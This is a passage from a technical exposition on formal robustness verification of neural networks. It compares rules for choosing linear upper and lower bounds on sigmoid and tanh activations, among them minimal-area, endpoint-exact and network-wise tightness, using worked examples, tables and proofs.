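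Later work applied the area criterion to functions without a known shape. LinSyn (2022) fits lines to sampled values of the function, then uses an automated solver to check that they are valid. SOL (2023) computes near-optimal lines from a limit on how fast the function can change. Kern and colleagues point out that both produce one fixed pair of lines per interval, and that the soundness step, which takes a lot of computation, has to be repeated for every new pair.

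### A tangent parallel to the other line

DeepCert, the verifier of Wu and Zhang, follows a different rule when one of the two lines is the chord. It compares the chord's slope $k$ with the slopes of the curve at the two ends:

- If $\sigma'(l) > k > \sigma'(u)$, the chord is the lower line, and the upper line is the tangent with the same slope $k$.
- If $\sigma'(l) < k < \sigma'(u)$, the chord is the upper line, and the lower line is the tangent with slope $k$.
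- If both end slopes are below $k$, the chord cuts through the curve, and DeepCert takes the two limiting tangents.

Both end slopes cannot exceed $k$ for a sigmoid-like function. On $[-2,2]$ the last case applies, so DeepCert and VeriNet draw the same lines. On other intervals they can differ. The table gives the area between the upper line and the curve for three rules, with CROWN's rule in the form that uses midpoint tangents:

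| Activation and interval | Least area | DeepCert's rule | CROWN's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| tanh on $[0,2]$ | 0.198 | 0.204 | 0.198 |
| sigmoid on $[-2,2]$ | 0.109 | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| sigmoid on $[-0.5,4]$ | 0.290 | 0.291 | 0.647 |
| sigmoid on $[-2,6]$ | 1.171 | 1.608 | 1.608 |

The parallel tangent adds very little area in the first and third rows. The added area is larger in the last row because DeepCert uses the limiting tangent there, although the tangent at the midpoint $z = 2$ is valid.

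Wu and Zhang use a picture of the curves to argue for DeepCert's upper line, the tangent parallel to the chord, but the choice can be justified precisely where $\sigma$ is concave on $[l, u]$. There, an upper tangent $h(z)$ has error $h(z) - \sigma(z)$, which is convex and therefore largest at $l$ or $u$. The parallel tangent has equal errors at both ends. Making it steeper increases the error at $u$, and making it shallower increases the error at $l$, so the parallel tangent has the smallest maximum error. The tangent at the midpoint has the smallest average error.

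For tanh on $[0,2]$, the midpoint tangent lies 0.342 above the curve at the left end and 0.218 above it at the right end. The parallel tangent, $0.482z + 0.283$, lies 0.283 above the curve at both ends.

The maximum gap matters for VeriNet because it determines the error terms. VeriNet keeps one linear expression per neuron, based on the lower lines, and adds an error term for each neuron equal to the largest gap between its upper and lower lines. On a concave stretch, both rules use the chord as the lower line, so the parallel tangent would give VeriNet a smaller error term than the upper line it uses. Neither of the two verifiers is consistently ahead in head-to-head tests.

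### What the criterion assumes

If the pre-activation is spread evenly over $[l,u]$, the area divided by $u-l$ is the average overestimation. On $[-2,2]$ this is 0.027 for each of the two lines. An even spread is more than the argument needs, though. Let the pre-activation have any distribution on the interval, with mean $\mu$. Because $h$ is a straight line, its average value is its value at the mean, and the expected overestimation is

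$$\mathbb{E}\big[h(z) - \sigma(z)\big] = h(\mu) - \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(z)\big].$$

Only $h(\mu)$ depends on the line. The best line on average is therefore the one that touches the hull at $\mu$, and the minimal-area line is best for every distribution whose mean is the midpoint.

There is good reason to expect such a mean in the first hidden layer. The input box is centred on the original input $x_0$, and the pre-activation is a linear function of the input, so the midpoint of the interval is the neuron's pre-activation at $x_0$. Any distribution of perturbations that is symmetric about $x_0$ therefore gives a mean pre-activation at the midpoint. This need not hold in deeper layers, because the proved interval is usually wider than the range of values the neuron can take, and the excess may be larger on one side.

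Minimising area also takes little computation. The midpoint tangent takes one evaluation of the function and one of its derivative, and the limiting tangent takes a few iterations. The lines depend only on $l$, $u$ and the activation function, not on the weights of later layers, so the verifier can compute them once and use them for every rival class. Kern and colleagues observed in 2026 that most methods for constructing fixed lines still minimise area. The minimal-area pair is also a natural starting point for a verifier that optimises its slopes numerically.

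Choosing a line by least area assumes that the error at the midpoint is the one that matters. A certified bound, however, is the minimum of a linear function over the box, not an average over inputs, so it depends on the lines' heights at the corner where that minimum falls. Each undominated line has the smallest expected error for some mean $\mu$, and the area criterion selects one of these lines without any information about that corner.

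The small network with $f(x) = 2\tanh(x) - \tanh(2x) + 0.3$ shows how much this can matter. The table sets the parallel tangent beside two of the upper lines already tried for its second hidden neuron:

| Tangent point | Area above the curve | Certified bound |
|---|---|---|
| $z = 1$ (least area) | 0.198 | −0.042 |
| $z = 0.907$ (parallel to the chord) | 0.204 | 0.017 |
| $z = 0.5$ | 0.386 | 0.181 |

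The midpoint tangent has the least area, but it is the only one of the three lines that fails to prove the property. The line with almost twice that area proves it by the widest margin. With the midpoint tangent, the bound on $f$ reaches its minimum at $x = 0$, where the neuron's pre-activation is 0. This is the left end of the pre-activation interval, where the tangent is farthest from the curve.

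## Exactness at the ends of the input interval

The minimal-area rule judges an upper line by its height at the midpoint of the pre-activation interval. In 2022 Zhang and colleagues proposed a rule for their verifier, NeWise, that fixes the line's height at an end instead. Their Definition 4 counts an upper line $h_U$ on $[l,u]$ as tightest if

$$h_U(u) = \sigma(u) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \int_l^u \big(h_U(z) - \sigma(z)\big)\,dz \ \text{ is minimal.}$$

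A lower line $h_L$ must satisfy $h_L(l) = \sigma(l)$ and again enclose the least area with the curve. The upper line that encloses the least area overall often does not equal $\sigma(u)$ at $u$, so minimizing the area only makes sense among lines that already satisfy the endpoint equation.

Zhang and colleagues use the name "neuron-wise tightest" only for this rule, although least area is also a single-neuron criterion. "Endpoint-exact" is a clearer name for a line that satisfies the equation.

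### The three cases

Every upper line through the curve's right end has the form $\sigma(u) - m(u-z)$, so these lines differ only in their slope $m$. A steeper one is lower at every point left of $u$. The steepest valid line therefore has the least area, and it is also pointwise tighter than all the other endpoint-exact upper lines. It is valid as long as it doesn't cut through the curve:

$$m \;\leq\; \frac{\sigma(u) - \sigma(z)}{u - z} \quad \text{for all } z \in [l,u).$$

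For an S-shaped curve, the right-hand side is smallest at one of the two extremes. At $z = l$ it equals the slope of the chord, $k = (\sigma(u)-\sigma(l))/(u-l)$, and as $z$ approaches $u$ it tends to $\sigma'(u)$. The same argument works for lower lines through the left end, which gives

$$h_U(z) = \sigma(u) - \min\big(k, \sigma'(u)\big)(u - z), \qquad h_L(z) = \sigma(l) + \min\big(k, \sigma'(l)\big)(z - l).$$

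Zhang and colleagues write this out as three cases, using the same comparison of slopes as DeepCert:

- If $\sigma'(l) < k < \sigma'(u)$, the upper line is the chord, $\sigma(l) + k(z-l)$, and the lower line is the tangent at $l$, $\sigma(l) + \sigma'(l)(z-l)$.
- If $\sigma'(u) < k < \sigma'(l)$, the upper line is the tangent at $u$, $\sigma(u) + \sigma'(u)(z-u)$, and the lower line is the chord, $\sigma(u) + k(z-u)$.
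- If both end slopes are below $k$, the upper line is the tangent at $u$ and the lower line is the tangent at $l$.

The sigmoid on $[-2, 0.5]$ illustrates the first case, tanh on $[0,2]$ the second, and the sigmoid on $[-2,2]$ the third. In every case, the rule selects the shallowest undominated line for both the upper and the lower bound.

The rule also covers ReLU. On an interval that contains zero, it takes the chord as the upper line and the constant 0 as the lower line. On $[-1,3]$, CROWN's least-area rule instead takes $z$ as the lower line, which is −1 at the left end, where ReLU is 0.

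### Where it agrees with the minimal-area rule

When the chord is a valid bound, both rules use it, because it has the least area and is exact at both endpoints. In the first two cases, the rules therefore give the same line on one side of the curve and differ only on the other. On that side, the endpoint-exact rule uses the tangent at an endpoint, while the minimal-area rule uses the tangent at the midpoint or as near to it as validity allows. In the third case, the rules give different lines on both sides.

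A line that is exact at an endpoint can leave much more area between itself and the curve than the midpoint tangent does. For tanh on $[0,2]$, the tangent at 2 is $0.071z + 0.823$, and the area between it and the curve is 0.462, compared with 0.198 for the midpoint tangent. Henriksen and Lomuscio noted while deriving their midpoint rule that the area has a local maximum when the tangent point is at an end of the interval. For the sigmoid on $[-2,2]$, the endpoint-exact rule picks the undominated upper line with the most area.

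On an interval that crosses the inflection point, many verifiers make the opposite choice and start the upper line at the curve's left end. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) describes one such verifier, whose upper line is exact at $l$ and overshoots at $u$.

### Why protect the output range

Both endpoint-exact lines rise from left to right, so the upper line is highest at $u$, where it equals $\sigma(u)$, and the lower line is lowest at $l$, where it equals $\sigma(l)$. Together they confine the neuron's output to $[\sigma(l), \sigma(u)]$, the exact range of the activation on the interval. If they went beyond this range, the next layer's intervals would be wider and its lines looser.

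Zhang and colleagues arrived at this aim by tracking the intervals that two other verifiers, VeriNet and DeepCert, computed in two sigmoid networks with five hidden layers each. On one network VeriNet certified the larger radius, and most of its intervals were shorter than DeepCert's in all but one layer from the second on. On the other network DeepCert certified the larger radius, and the pattern reversed.

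This is modest evidence for the rule. It comes from only two networks, and some correlation is expected because a verifier computes its intermediate intervals and its final bound by the same procedure. The measurements also do not show that endpoint-exact lines produce narrow intervals, since neither verifier usually uses such lines.

### Three pairs of lines on [−2, 2]

The sigmoid on $[-2,2]$ shows what the endpoint condition secures and what it leaves open. The table compares three valid pairs, with the area between the two lines and the output range that they imply:

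| Pair | Upper line | Lower line | Area between the lines | Implied output range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constants | $0.881$ | $0.119$ | 3.05 | [0.119, 0.881] |
| Endpoint tangents | $0.105z + 0.671$ | $0.105z + 0.329$ | 1.37 | [0.119, 0.881] |
| Minimal-area lines | $0.204z + 0.527$ | $0.204z + 0.473$ | 0.22 | [0.065, 0.935] |

The constant bounds and the endpoint tangents both give the exact output range. The minimal-area lines overshoot it by 0.055 at each end, so their range is 14 percent too wide, even though the area between them is less than a sixth of the area between the endpoint tangents.

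The constants are the bounds of interval propagation, and they too are endpoint-exact. Only the area clause in Definition 4 distinguishes them from the tangents. *DualApp* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) restates the criterion without that clause, calling an approximation tightest if it preserves the activation's output range. The constants qualify under that wording, even though the endpoint tangents are pointwise tighter.

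The difference matters because backsubstitution keeps track of the pre-activation $z$. If a verifier passed only output ranges from layer to layer, the constants would be as good as the tangents. But once the value of $z$ is known, the constants leave the output uncertain by 0.762, the endpoint tangents by 0.342 and the minimal-area lines by 0.055. The endpoint-exact pair therefore works well for bounding the output when nothing more is known about $z$, and the minimal-area pair for bounding it at a given $z$.

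Verifiers had combined an exact output range with least area before NeWise. In 2018 Singh, Gehr and colleagues, in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, did so for their verifier DeepZ, which describes each neuron by one linear expression plus an error term and so needs parallel lines. If the lines have slope $\lambda$ and meet the curve at its two ends, the area between them is

$$A(\lambda) = \big(\sigma(u) - \sigma(l) - \lambda(u-l)\big)(u-l), \qquad 0 \leq \lambda \leq \min\big(\sigma'(l), \sigma'(u)\big).$$

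The area between the lines shrinks as $\lambda$ grows, so the constant bounds ($\lambda = 0$) are the worst choice and the smaller of the two end slopes is the best. On $[-2,2]$ the end slopes are equal, and DeepZ and NeWise give the same lines. On $[-2,6]$ the curve is almost flat at the right end, so both DeepZ lines must be almost flat too, and they enclose an area of 6.87. In NeWise, the lower line can take the steeper slope of the curve at −2, which reduces the area to 3.59.

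### The price in the middle

The main objection to making a bound exact at one end is that its error can be large elsewhere. On $[-2,2]$, the sigmoid's tangent at $z = 2$ is an upper bound that lies 0.171 above the sigmoid at $z = 0$, over six times as far as the minimal-area line. At $z = -2$ the tangent's error is 0.342, while the minimal-area line is exact. The tangent is exact at $z = 2$, where the minimal-area line's error is 0.055.

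Errors in the middle of the interval may never affect the certified bound. They don't loosen it if the corner of the input box that determines the bound puts the neuron's input at the end where its line is exact.

A small network that Wu and colleagues use as an example allows a test. The ranges they print fit a network with inputs $x_1, x_2 \in [-1,1]$, first-layer neurons $h_1 = \sigma(x_1 + x_2)$ and $h_2 = \sigma(x_1 - x_2)$, and second-layer pre-activations $3h_1 + h_2$ and $2h_1 - h_2$. Both first-layer neurons have the pre-activation interval $[-2,2]$. Exact arithmetic gives these intervals for the second layer:

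| Second-layer pre-activation | True range | With endpoint tangents | With minimal-area lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3h_1 + h_2$ | [0.858, 3.142] | [0.687, 3.313] | [0.666, 3.334] |
| $2h_1 - h_2$ | [−0.266, 1.266] | [−0.432, 1.432] | [−0.398, 1.398] |

The endpoint tangents are better for one neuron and the minimal-area lines for the other. Wu and colleagues report that the minimal-area lines are better for both, because they give the first interval as $[0.694, 3.292]$. The upper limit looks like an arithmetic slip, since their own coefficients give $4 \cdot 0.527 + 6 \cdot 0.204 = 3.332$. Their other figures agree with the table up to rounding.

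Why the result changes is easiest to see in the lower limits. Both occur at the corner $x_1 = x_2 = -1$, where the pre-activation of $h_1$ is −2 and that of $h_2$ is 0. No input can push both neurons to −2 at once. The endpoint tangents lose nothing on $h_1$ and 0.171 on $h_2$. The minimal-area lines lose 0.027 on $h_2$ and 0.055 for each unit of weight on $h_1$. If $h_1$ has weight $w$ and $h_2$ has weight 1 or −1, the endpoint tangents win when

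$$0.055\,w + 0.027 > 0.171,$$

which means a weight above about 2.6. A weight of 3 passes this threshold and a weight of 2 does not. Neither pair of lines is better in itself, even for two neurons with the same interval in the same layer.

The network with $f(x) = 2\tanh(x) - \tanh(2x) + 0.3$ is a much worse case for the endpoint-exact rule. The rule keeps the chord as the lower line for the first hidden neuron and gives the second one the upper line $0.071z + 0.823$, so that

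$$f(x) \;\geq\; 1.523x - (0.141x + 0.823) + 0.3 \;=\; 1.382x - 0.523.$$

The certified bound is −0.523, compared with −0.042 for the midpoint tangent and −0.664 for interval propagation. The minimum is at $x = 0$, the opposite end of the interval from where the upper line is exact. As $x$ grows, one neuron raises $f$ and the other lowers it, and the first neuron's larger contribution determines which end gives the minimum. This conflict does not arise in networks whose weights are all non-negative, and Zhang and colleagues prove that their rule is optimal for those networks.

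### Ends that the neuron never reaches

In deeper layers, the proved input intervals are usually wider than the true ranges, so a line that is exact at an end of the proved interval may be exact at an input that never occurs.

Wu and colleagues made this the starting point of DualApp. They proved that the tangent at the true upper limit of a pre-activation is tighter, over the values the pre-activation can take, than the tangent at any later point up to the proved limit, provided the curve is concave between the two limits. For example, suppose a verifier has proved the interval $[-2,2]$ for a sigmoid neuron whose pre-activation only ranges over $[-1,1]$. The tangent at 1 is a valid upper bound on all of $[-2,2]$. It touches the curve at 1 and lies 0.069 above it at −1. The tangent at 2 lies 0.045 above the curve at 1 and 0.297 above it at −1.

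Computing the true range is as hard as verification, so DualApp estimates it with a range that lies inside it. It runs sampled inputs through the network, or takes one gradient step from the original input towards each extreme, and records the smallest and largest pre-activations. It then moves the tangent points from the proved ends to these estimated ends. If a tangent there would not be valid on the whole proved interval, DualApp uses the limiting tangent instead. Because the lines are valid on the whole proved interval, the method is sound even if the estimate is poor. If the estimated and proved ends coincide, the lines are the same as NeWise's.

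With 1,000 random samples per image, DualApp certified a larger average radius than NeWise on 16 of 17 sigmoid networks, by up to 19 percent. Better estimates of the true ends may not explain all of this gain. Random changes to hundreds of pixels largely cancel out, so the sampled ranges probably lie well inside the true ones and shift the tangent points towards the midpoint, where the minimal-area rule would put many of them. But DualApp also certified larger radii than VeriNet on all 17 networks, so it does more than approximate that rule.

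## Tightness measured by the network's certified bound

Two neurons in the same layer with the same pre-activation interval can need different lines, so no rule based on one neuron alone can determine which lines are tightest. Instead, a choice of lines can be judged by the bound it gives at the network's output. Zhang and colleagues did this in their 2022 paper before proposing the endpoint-exact rule.

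### The definition and its theorem

When backsubstitution is finished, each output $s$ of the network lies between two linear functions of the input, $f_{L,s}$ below and $f_{U,s}$ above. Definition 3 of the paper calls the pair $(f_L, f_U)$ network-wise tightest if, for every other linear approximation $(\hat f_L, \hat f_U)$ and every output $s$,

$$\min_{x} f_{L,s}(x) \;\geq\; \min_{x} \hat f_{L,s}(x) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_{x} f_{U,s}(x) \;\leq\; \max_{x} \hat f_{U,s}(x),$$

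where $x$ ranges over the input box. If the inequalities hold against one particular rival, the pair is network-wise tighter than that rival.

The definition compares only these final numbers. It does not require $f_{L,s}$ to lie above $\hat f_{L,s}$ at every input, and the lines at individual neurons only have to be valid. The best set of lines may well include one that looks poor by area or output range.

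Theorem 1 states that a network-wise tighter approximation always gives a more precise verification result, meaning it proves everything the looser one proves. Suppose the looser approximation proves robustness. Then, for every rival class, its lower bound on the correct class's output exceeds its upper bound on the rival's output. The tighter approximation cannot lower that lower bound or raise that upper bound, so the inequality still holds.

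The theorem follows almost directly from the definition, but neither least area nor endpoint exactness comes with such a guarantee for networks in general. The theorem also extends to the certified radius, provided the approximation is tighter at every $\varepsilon$ the verifier tries, because the verifier recomputes its linear bounds for each one.

### Two neurons that need different rules

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the definition with a network that has two inputs $x_1, x_2 \in [-1,1]$ and two hidden neurons,

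$$h_1 = \sigma(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \sigma(x_1 - x_2),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. The outputs are $y_1 = 2h_1 + 2h_2$ and $y_2 = 3h_1 - 5h_2$, and the property is that $y_1$ exceeds $y_2$ everywhere in the box. Subtracting gives

$$f = y_1 - y_2 = 7h_2 - h_1 = 7\,\sigma(x_1 - x_2) - \sigma(x_1 + x_2).$$

The property is true. The smallest value of $f$ is about 0.334, at $x_1 = -1$, $x_2 = 1$, where the first neuron's pre-activation is 0 and the second's is −2.

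Both pre-activations range over $[-2,2]$, so the minimal-area lines are $0.204z + 0.527$ and $0.204z + 0.473$, and the endpoint tangents are $0.105z + 0.671$ and $0.105z + 0.329$. A lower bound on $f$ needs a lower line for $h_2$ and an upper line for $h_1$. With the endpoint tangents, for example,

$$f \;\geq\; 7\,\big(0.105(x_1 - x_2) + 0.329\big) - \big(0.105(x_1 + x_2) + 0.671\big) \;=\; 0.630x_1 - 0.840x_2 + 1.634,$$

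whose minimum over the box is 0.164. The table gives the certified bound for four choices of lines, together with the figures that Zhang and colleagues published:

| Lines | Published bound | Bound with unrounded lines |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal-area lines for both neurons | −0.079 | −0.075 |
| Constants (interval propagation) | not given | −0.046 |
| Endpoint tangents for both neurons | 0.177 | 0.164 |
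| Lines optimised for the bound | 0.307 | 0.307 |

The minimal-area lines fail to prove the property. They do worse here than interval propagation, although the area between them is less than a tenth of the area between the constant bounds that interval propagation uses. The endpoint tangents prove the property. Zhang and colleagues found the best bound by a numerical search over tangent points. It uses the endpoint tangent for $h_2$ and the minimal-area line for $h_1$. Swapping these two choices gives −0.219, the worst result.

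Rounding explains the differences between the two columns. The paper prints the endpoint tangents with slope 0.104 instead of 0.10499, and the printed lines reproduce 0.177 exactly. The slope enters the bound 14 times, 6 through $x_1$ and 8 through $x_2$, so an error of 0.001 shifts the result by 0.014. The rounded line $0.104z + 0.670$ is also not a valid upper line, because at $z = 2$ its value is 0.878, which is below the sigmoid's 0.881. The conclusions do not change, but a verifier has to round its lines away from the curve.

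### What the definition asks for

Definition 3 applies to every output of the network separately, whereas the property concerns the difference between two outputs. In this example the two views give opposite rankings:

| Lines | Range of $y_1$ | Range of $y_2$ | Lower bound on $y_1$ minus upper bound on $y_2$ | Direct bound on $y_1 - y_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint tangents | [0.897, 3.103] | [−3.416, 1.416] | −0.520 | 0.164 |
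| Minimal-area lines | [1.075, 2.925] | [−3.259, 1.259] | −0.185 | −0.075 |

The minimal-area lines give a narrower range for both outputs, tighter at both ends. They are therefore network-wise tighter by Definition 3 as written, yet only the endpoint tangents prove the property. In their Example 3, Zhang and colleagues wrongly state that the endpoint tangents give tighter ranges for both $y_1$ and $y_2$. Their own printed lines are enough to show the mistake.

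Theorem 1 still holds, because its proof compares separate bounds on the two outputs, and neither pair of lines passes that test. But the test is weaker than it needs to be. The published figures in the example are bounds on the difference, and the theorem would be false for such bounds if $y_1$ and $y_2$ counted as the outputs.

The remedy is again to subtract the outputs before bounding them, so that the difference is the network's only output. *Automated Design of Linear Bounding Functions for Sigmoidal Nonlinearities in Neural Networks* (König, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sets up the whole verification problem this way, with an extra final layer that performs the subtraction. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* describes the same step for any set of linear output constraints. With $f$ as the single output, Definition 3 correctly ranks the endpoint tangents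 above the minimal-area lines.

Another difficulty is that one approximation may not be best for every output. The smallest value of $y_1$ is 1.076, at $x_1 = -1$, $x_2 = 0$, where both pre-activations are −1. A certified bound can reach this value only if the lower lines of both neurons touch the curve at −1. The upper bound on $y_2$ also uses the lower line of $h_2$, because $h_2$ has a negative weight in $y_2$. If that line is the tangent at −1, no upper line for $h_1$ can bring the bound on $y_2$ below 1.220. Using the tangent at about −1.79 lowers the bound on $y_2$ to 0.995, but the lower bound on $y_1$ can then be at most 0.959.

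So this network has no network-wise tightest approximation if all bounds must share one set of lines. But they don't have to, because any valid line is sound for any bound, and a verifier can run backsubstitution separately for each bound, with different lines. Zhang and colleagues in effect allow this when they turn the definition into optimisation problems, one for each output and direction.

Bounding a single output from below and from above can also create a conflict in networks with more than one hidden layer. With one hidden layer, the lower bound uses the lower lines of neurons with positive weights and the upper lines of the rest, and the upper bound uses the remaining lines. In deeper networks, the lines of an early layer also determine the intervals of later layers, and both bounds depend on those intervals. The same line may also enter both bounds directly, because the collected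 coefficient of an early neuron can have different signs in the two calculations. Luna, which optimises slopes for ReLU networks, uses separate slopes for the lower and upper bounds because shared slopes often give less precise bounds.

Wu and colleagues restated the definition in 2022 "with respect to an output neuron", calling a choice of lines network-wise tightest if that neuron's range is the most precise. This removes the competition between outputs but keeps both directions. A robustness proof needs only one. For a fixed difference $f$, let $g_h$ be the linear lower bound that backsubstitution produces from a choice $h$ of lines for all neurons. A choice is then network-wise tightest if it attains

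$$\max_{h}\; \min_{x \,\in\, \text{box}} \; g_h(x).$$

In this form, any two choices of lines can be compared, because each yields one number. Current work usually measures tightness this way too. For example, *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) judges a method by how close its certified lower bound comes to the true minimum. But the formula gives no method for choosing the lines, and König and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it remained unclear how to choose them for sigmoid-like activations so that the final bound is tight.

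### The gap at the worst input

With one hidden layer, it is possible to say exactly how each line affects the certified bound. Write $f(x) = \sum_i c_i\,\sigma(z_i(x)) + d$, and let $h_i$ be the line that backsubstitution uses for neuron $i$, lower if $c_i$ is positive and upper if it is negative. Replacing $\sigma$ by $h_i$ lowers the expression by $|c_i|$ times the vertical distance between the line and the curve. Hence, at every input,

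$$f(x) - g(x) = \sum_i |c_i|\; \big|h_i(z_i(x)) - \sigma(z_i(x))\big|.$$

The verifier returns the minimum of $g$. Let $x^*$ be an input where $g$ takes it, which can always be a corner of the box. Then

$$\text{certified bound} \;=\; f(x^*) - \sum_i |c_i|\; \big|h_i(z_i(x^*)) - \sigma(z_i(x^*))\big|.$$

As long as the minimum stays at $x^*$, the bound depends only on the gaps between the lines and the curve at $x^*$, however large the gaps are elsewhere.

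In the two-neuron network, the weight of 7 on $h_2$ decides the matter. It makes $g$ increase with $x_1$ and decrease with $x_2$ for all four choices of lines except the constants, for which every corner gives the same value. So $x^*$ can be taken as the corner $(-1, 1)$ throughout, which is also where $f$ itself is smallest. The certified bound is therefore 0.334 minus two gaps:

| Lines | $7 \times$ gap of $h_2$ at $z = -2$ | $1 \times$ gap of $h_1$ at $z = 0$ | Certified bound |
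|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal-area for both | 0.382 | 0.027 | −0.075 |
| Constants for both | 0 | 0.381 | −0.046 |
| Endpoint tangents for both | 0 | 0.171 | 0.164 |
| Endpoint tangent for $h_2$, minimal-area line for $h_1$ | 0 | 0.027 | 0.307 |

The best rule for each neuron depends on where the neuron is in its interval. The second neuron is at the left end, where the endpoint-exact lower line has no error. The minimal-area line has a gap of 0.055 there, which the weight multiplies by 7. The first neuron is at the midpoint, where the minimal-area line is by construction the closest valid line.

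No other choice of lines gives a certified bound above 0.307. The certified bound is the minimum of $g$ over the box, so it cannot exceed the value of $g$ at the same corner, $(-1,1)$. That value is 7 times the height of a lower line at −2, minus the height of an upper line at 0. The first height is at most $\sigma(-2) = 0.119$ and the second is at least 0.527, so the bound is at most 0.307, which the mixture attains.

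The rankings for $y_2$ and $f$ also differ because of the weights. With either pair of lines, the upper bound on $y_2$ occurs at the same corner, with the neurons in the same positions, but the weights are 3 on $h_1$ and −5 on $h_2$. The loss is $3 \times 0.171 = 0.512$ with the endpoint tangents and $3 \times 0.027 + 5 \times 0.055 = 0.355$ with the minimal-area lines. The ratio of the weights in magnitude is 1.7 for $y_2$, below the earlier threshold of about 2.6 for these two pairs of lines, compared with 7 for $f$.

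### Where the worst input puts a neuron

Area measures a line by its gap at the midpoint of the pre-activation interval, and endpoint exactness measures it by its gap at one end. The certified bound depends on the gap at $z_i(x^*)$, which can be anywhere in the interval. For one hidden layer there is a formula for this point. Let $g(x) = a \cdot x + e$, and let $w_{ij}$ be the weight from input $j$ to neuron $i$. The minimum of $g$ lies at $x^*_j = x_{0,j} - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(a_j)$, so

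$$z_i(x^*) = m_i - \varepsilon \sum_j w_{ij}\,\mathrm{sign}(a_j),$$

where $m_i$ is the midpoint of the neuron's interval. The left end of the interval is $m_i - \varepsilon \sum_j |w_{ij}|$. The neuron reaches it only if each of its nonzero weights has the same sign as the corresponding $a_j$, and it reaches the right end only if all the signs are opposite. If the weights bear no relation to the signs of $a$, the terms largely cancel and the neuron stays near its midpoint. In the example $a$ has signs $(+,-)$. The weights of $h_2$ are $(1,-1)$, which agree completely, and those of $h_1$ are $(1,1)$, which cancel.

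The neurons are not entirely free to sit anywhere, because they determine $a$ themselves. If $\alpha_i$ is the slope of the line used for neuron $i$, then $a_j = \sum_i c_i \alpha_i w_{ij}$. Multiplying each neuron's displacement by $c_i\alpha_i$ and adding up gives

$$\sum_i c_i\,\alpha_i\,\big(m_i - z_i(x^*)\big) \;=\; \varepsilon \sum_j |a_j| \;\geq\; 0.$$

When slopes are never negative, as here, neurons with positive coefficients tend to sit below their midpoints and neurons with negative coefficients above. The endpoint-exact lines are exact on those same sides. This supports the endpoint-exact rule, but the argument holds only for the weighted sum, not for every neuron, because the other neurons can push one with a small coefficient to the wrong end of its interval.

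That is why the endpoint-exact rule did so badly in the network with $f(x) = 2\tanh(x) - \tanh(2x) + 0.3$, where the first neuron causes the second to be evaluated at the wrong end of its interval.

This network also shows that choosing lines that are exact at the worst input can loosen the certified bound. With the midpoint tangent as the second neuron's upper line, the worst input is $x = 0$, where a gap of 0.342 lowers the bound to −0.042. The tangent at $z = 0$ removes this gap, but it is much steeper, so $g$ now decreases with $x$ and the minimum moves to $x = 1$, where the line is 1.036 above the curve. The bound falls to $0.859 - 1.036 = -0.177$.

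A smaller gap at the worst input doesn't guarantee a better bound either, if the two choices have different worst inputs. The tangent at $z = 0.5$ has its worst input at $x = 1$ too, with a gap of 0.678, about twice that of the midpoint tangent at $x = 0$. Its bound is still better, at 0.181, because $f$ is 0.859 at $x = 1$ and only 0.3 at $x = 0$. The sum of gaps is the error of $g$ at $x^*$. The certified bound falls short of the true minimum by at most this error, and by exactly this error only when $f$ is also smallest at $x^*$.

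### Width is not the same as error

One could replace the gap at the worst input with a quantity that does not depend on the input, such as the distance between a neuron's two lines. Tang (2022), in *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods*, started from the intuition that the result depends on the width of the band between the lines around the boundary points, then analysed parallel lines, where the width is the same everywhere.

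For parallel lines, Albool and Shoukry (2026), in *BernBRS*, proved an exact identity that holds for any number of layers. Their verifier searches for the inputs that lead to a given set of outputs, in networks whose activations are polynomials. If $L(x)$ and $U(x)$ are the linear lower and upper bounds on an output, then

$$U(x) - L(x) = \sum_i |\Lambda_i|\,\beta_i \quad \text{for every } x,$$

where the sum runs over all neurons in all layers, $\Lambda_i$ is the coefficient that backsubstitution has collected for neuron $i$ and $\beta_i$ is the vertical distance between its lines. Albool and Shoukry use the terms of this sum to decide which neuron's interval to split. Halving an interval divides $\beta_i$ by about four, so the neuron with the largest term promises the largest reduction.

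The identity is a good guide to where the looseness comes from, but it doesn't rank lines by their certified bound. In the two-neuron network, the lines in each pair are parallel, so the distance between $L$ and $U$ for the output $f$ is the same at every input. It is $8 \times 0.055 = 0.437$ with the minimal-area lines and $8 \times 0.342 = 2.733$ with the endpoint tangents (the products use unrounded widths). The minimal-area lines make this distance more than six times smaller but still give the worse certified bound.

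This is because the distance adds the errors of the lower and upper bounds, but a robustness proof needs only one of the bounds. At the corner $(-1,1)$, the minimal-area lines have a small total error, 0.437, but 0.410 of it is in the lower bound, which the proof uses. The endpoint tangents have an error of only 0.171 in the lower bound, and their error of 2.562 in the upper bound doesn't affect the proof.

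For lines that need not be parallel, the one-sided formula also extends to deeper networks. Each replacement during backsubstitution lowers the expression by the neuron's collected coefficient, taken without its sign, times the gap at that neuron's actual pre-activation. The substitutions between layers are exact, so the total error at an input is

$$f(x) - g(x) = \sum_i |\Lambda_i|\; \big|h_i(z_i(x)) - \sigma(z_i(x))\big|,$$

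now summed over all layers. The difference from a single hidden layer is that the coefficients are no longer fixed weights of the network. Each $\Lambda_i$ depends on the slopes chosen in later layers, and the interval on which $h_i$ must be valid depends on the lines chosen in earlier ones. A change to one line can therefore alter the weight of every gap before it and the available lines at every neuron after it, as well as the worst input at which all the gaps count.

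## When tighter lines guarantee a tighter network bound

Tightening the linear bounds at one neuron doesn't always tighten the bound on the network's output, but under certain conditions it does. Lyu and colleagues proved three results of this kind in 2019, and Zhang and colleagues added a fourth in 2022 for networks with non-negative weights.

### Backsubstitution as a linear program

Lyu and colleagues start by comparing backsubstitution with a linear program, the problem of minimising a linear function under linear constraints. Suppose every neuron has one lower and one upper bounding line. The program treats all pre-activations $z$ and activations $h$ as variables and minimises the output subject to four constraints:

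- the input $x$ lies in the box;
- $z^{(k)} = W^{(k)} h^{(k-1)} + b^{(k)}$ in every layer;
- each $h_i$ lies between its neuron's two lines at $z_i$;
- each $z_i$ lies in its proved interval $[l_i, u_i]$.

The values that the real network computes satisfy all four constraints, so the minimum is a valid lower bound. The constraints also allow combinations of values that no real input produces, called "relaxed values" below.

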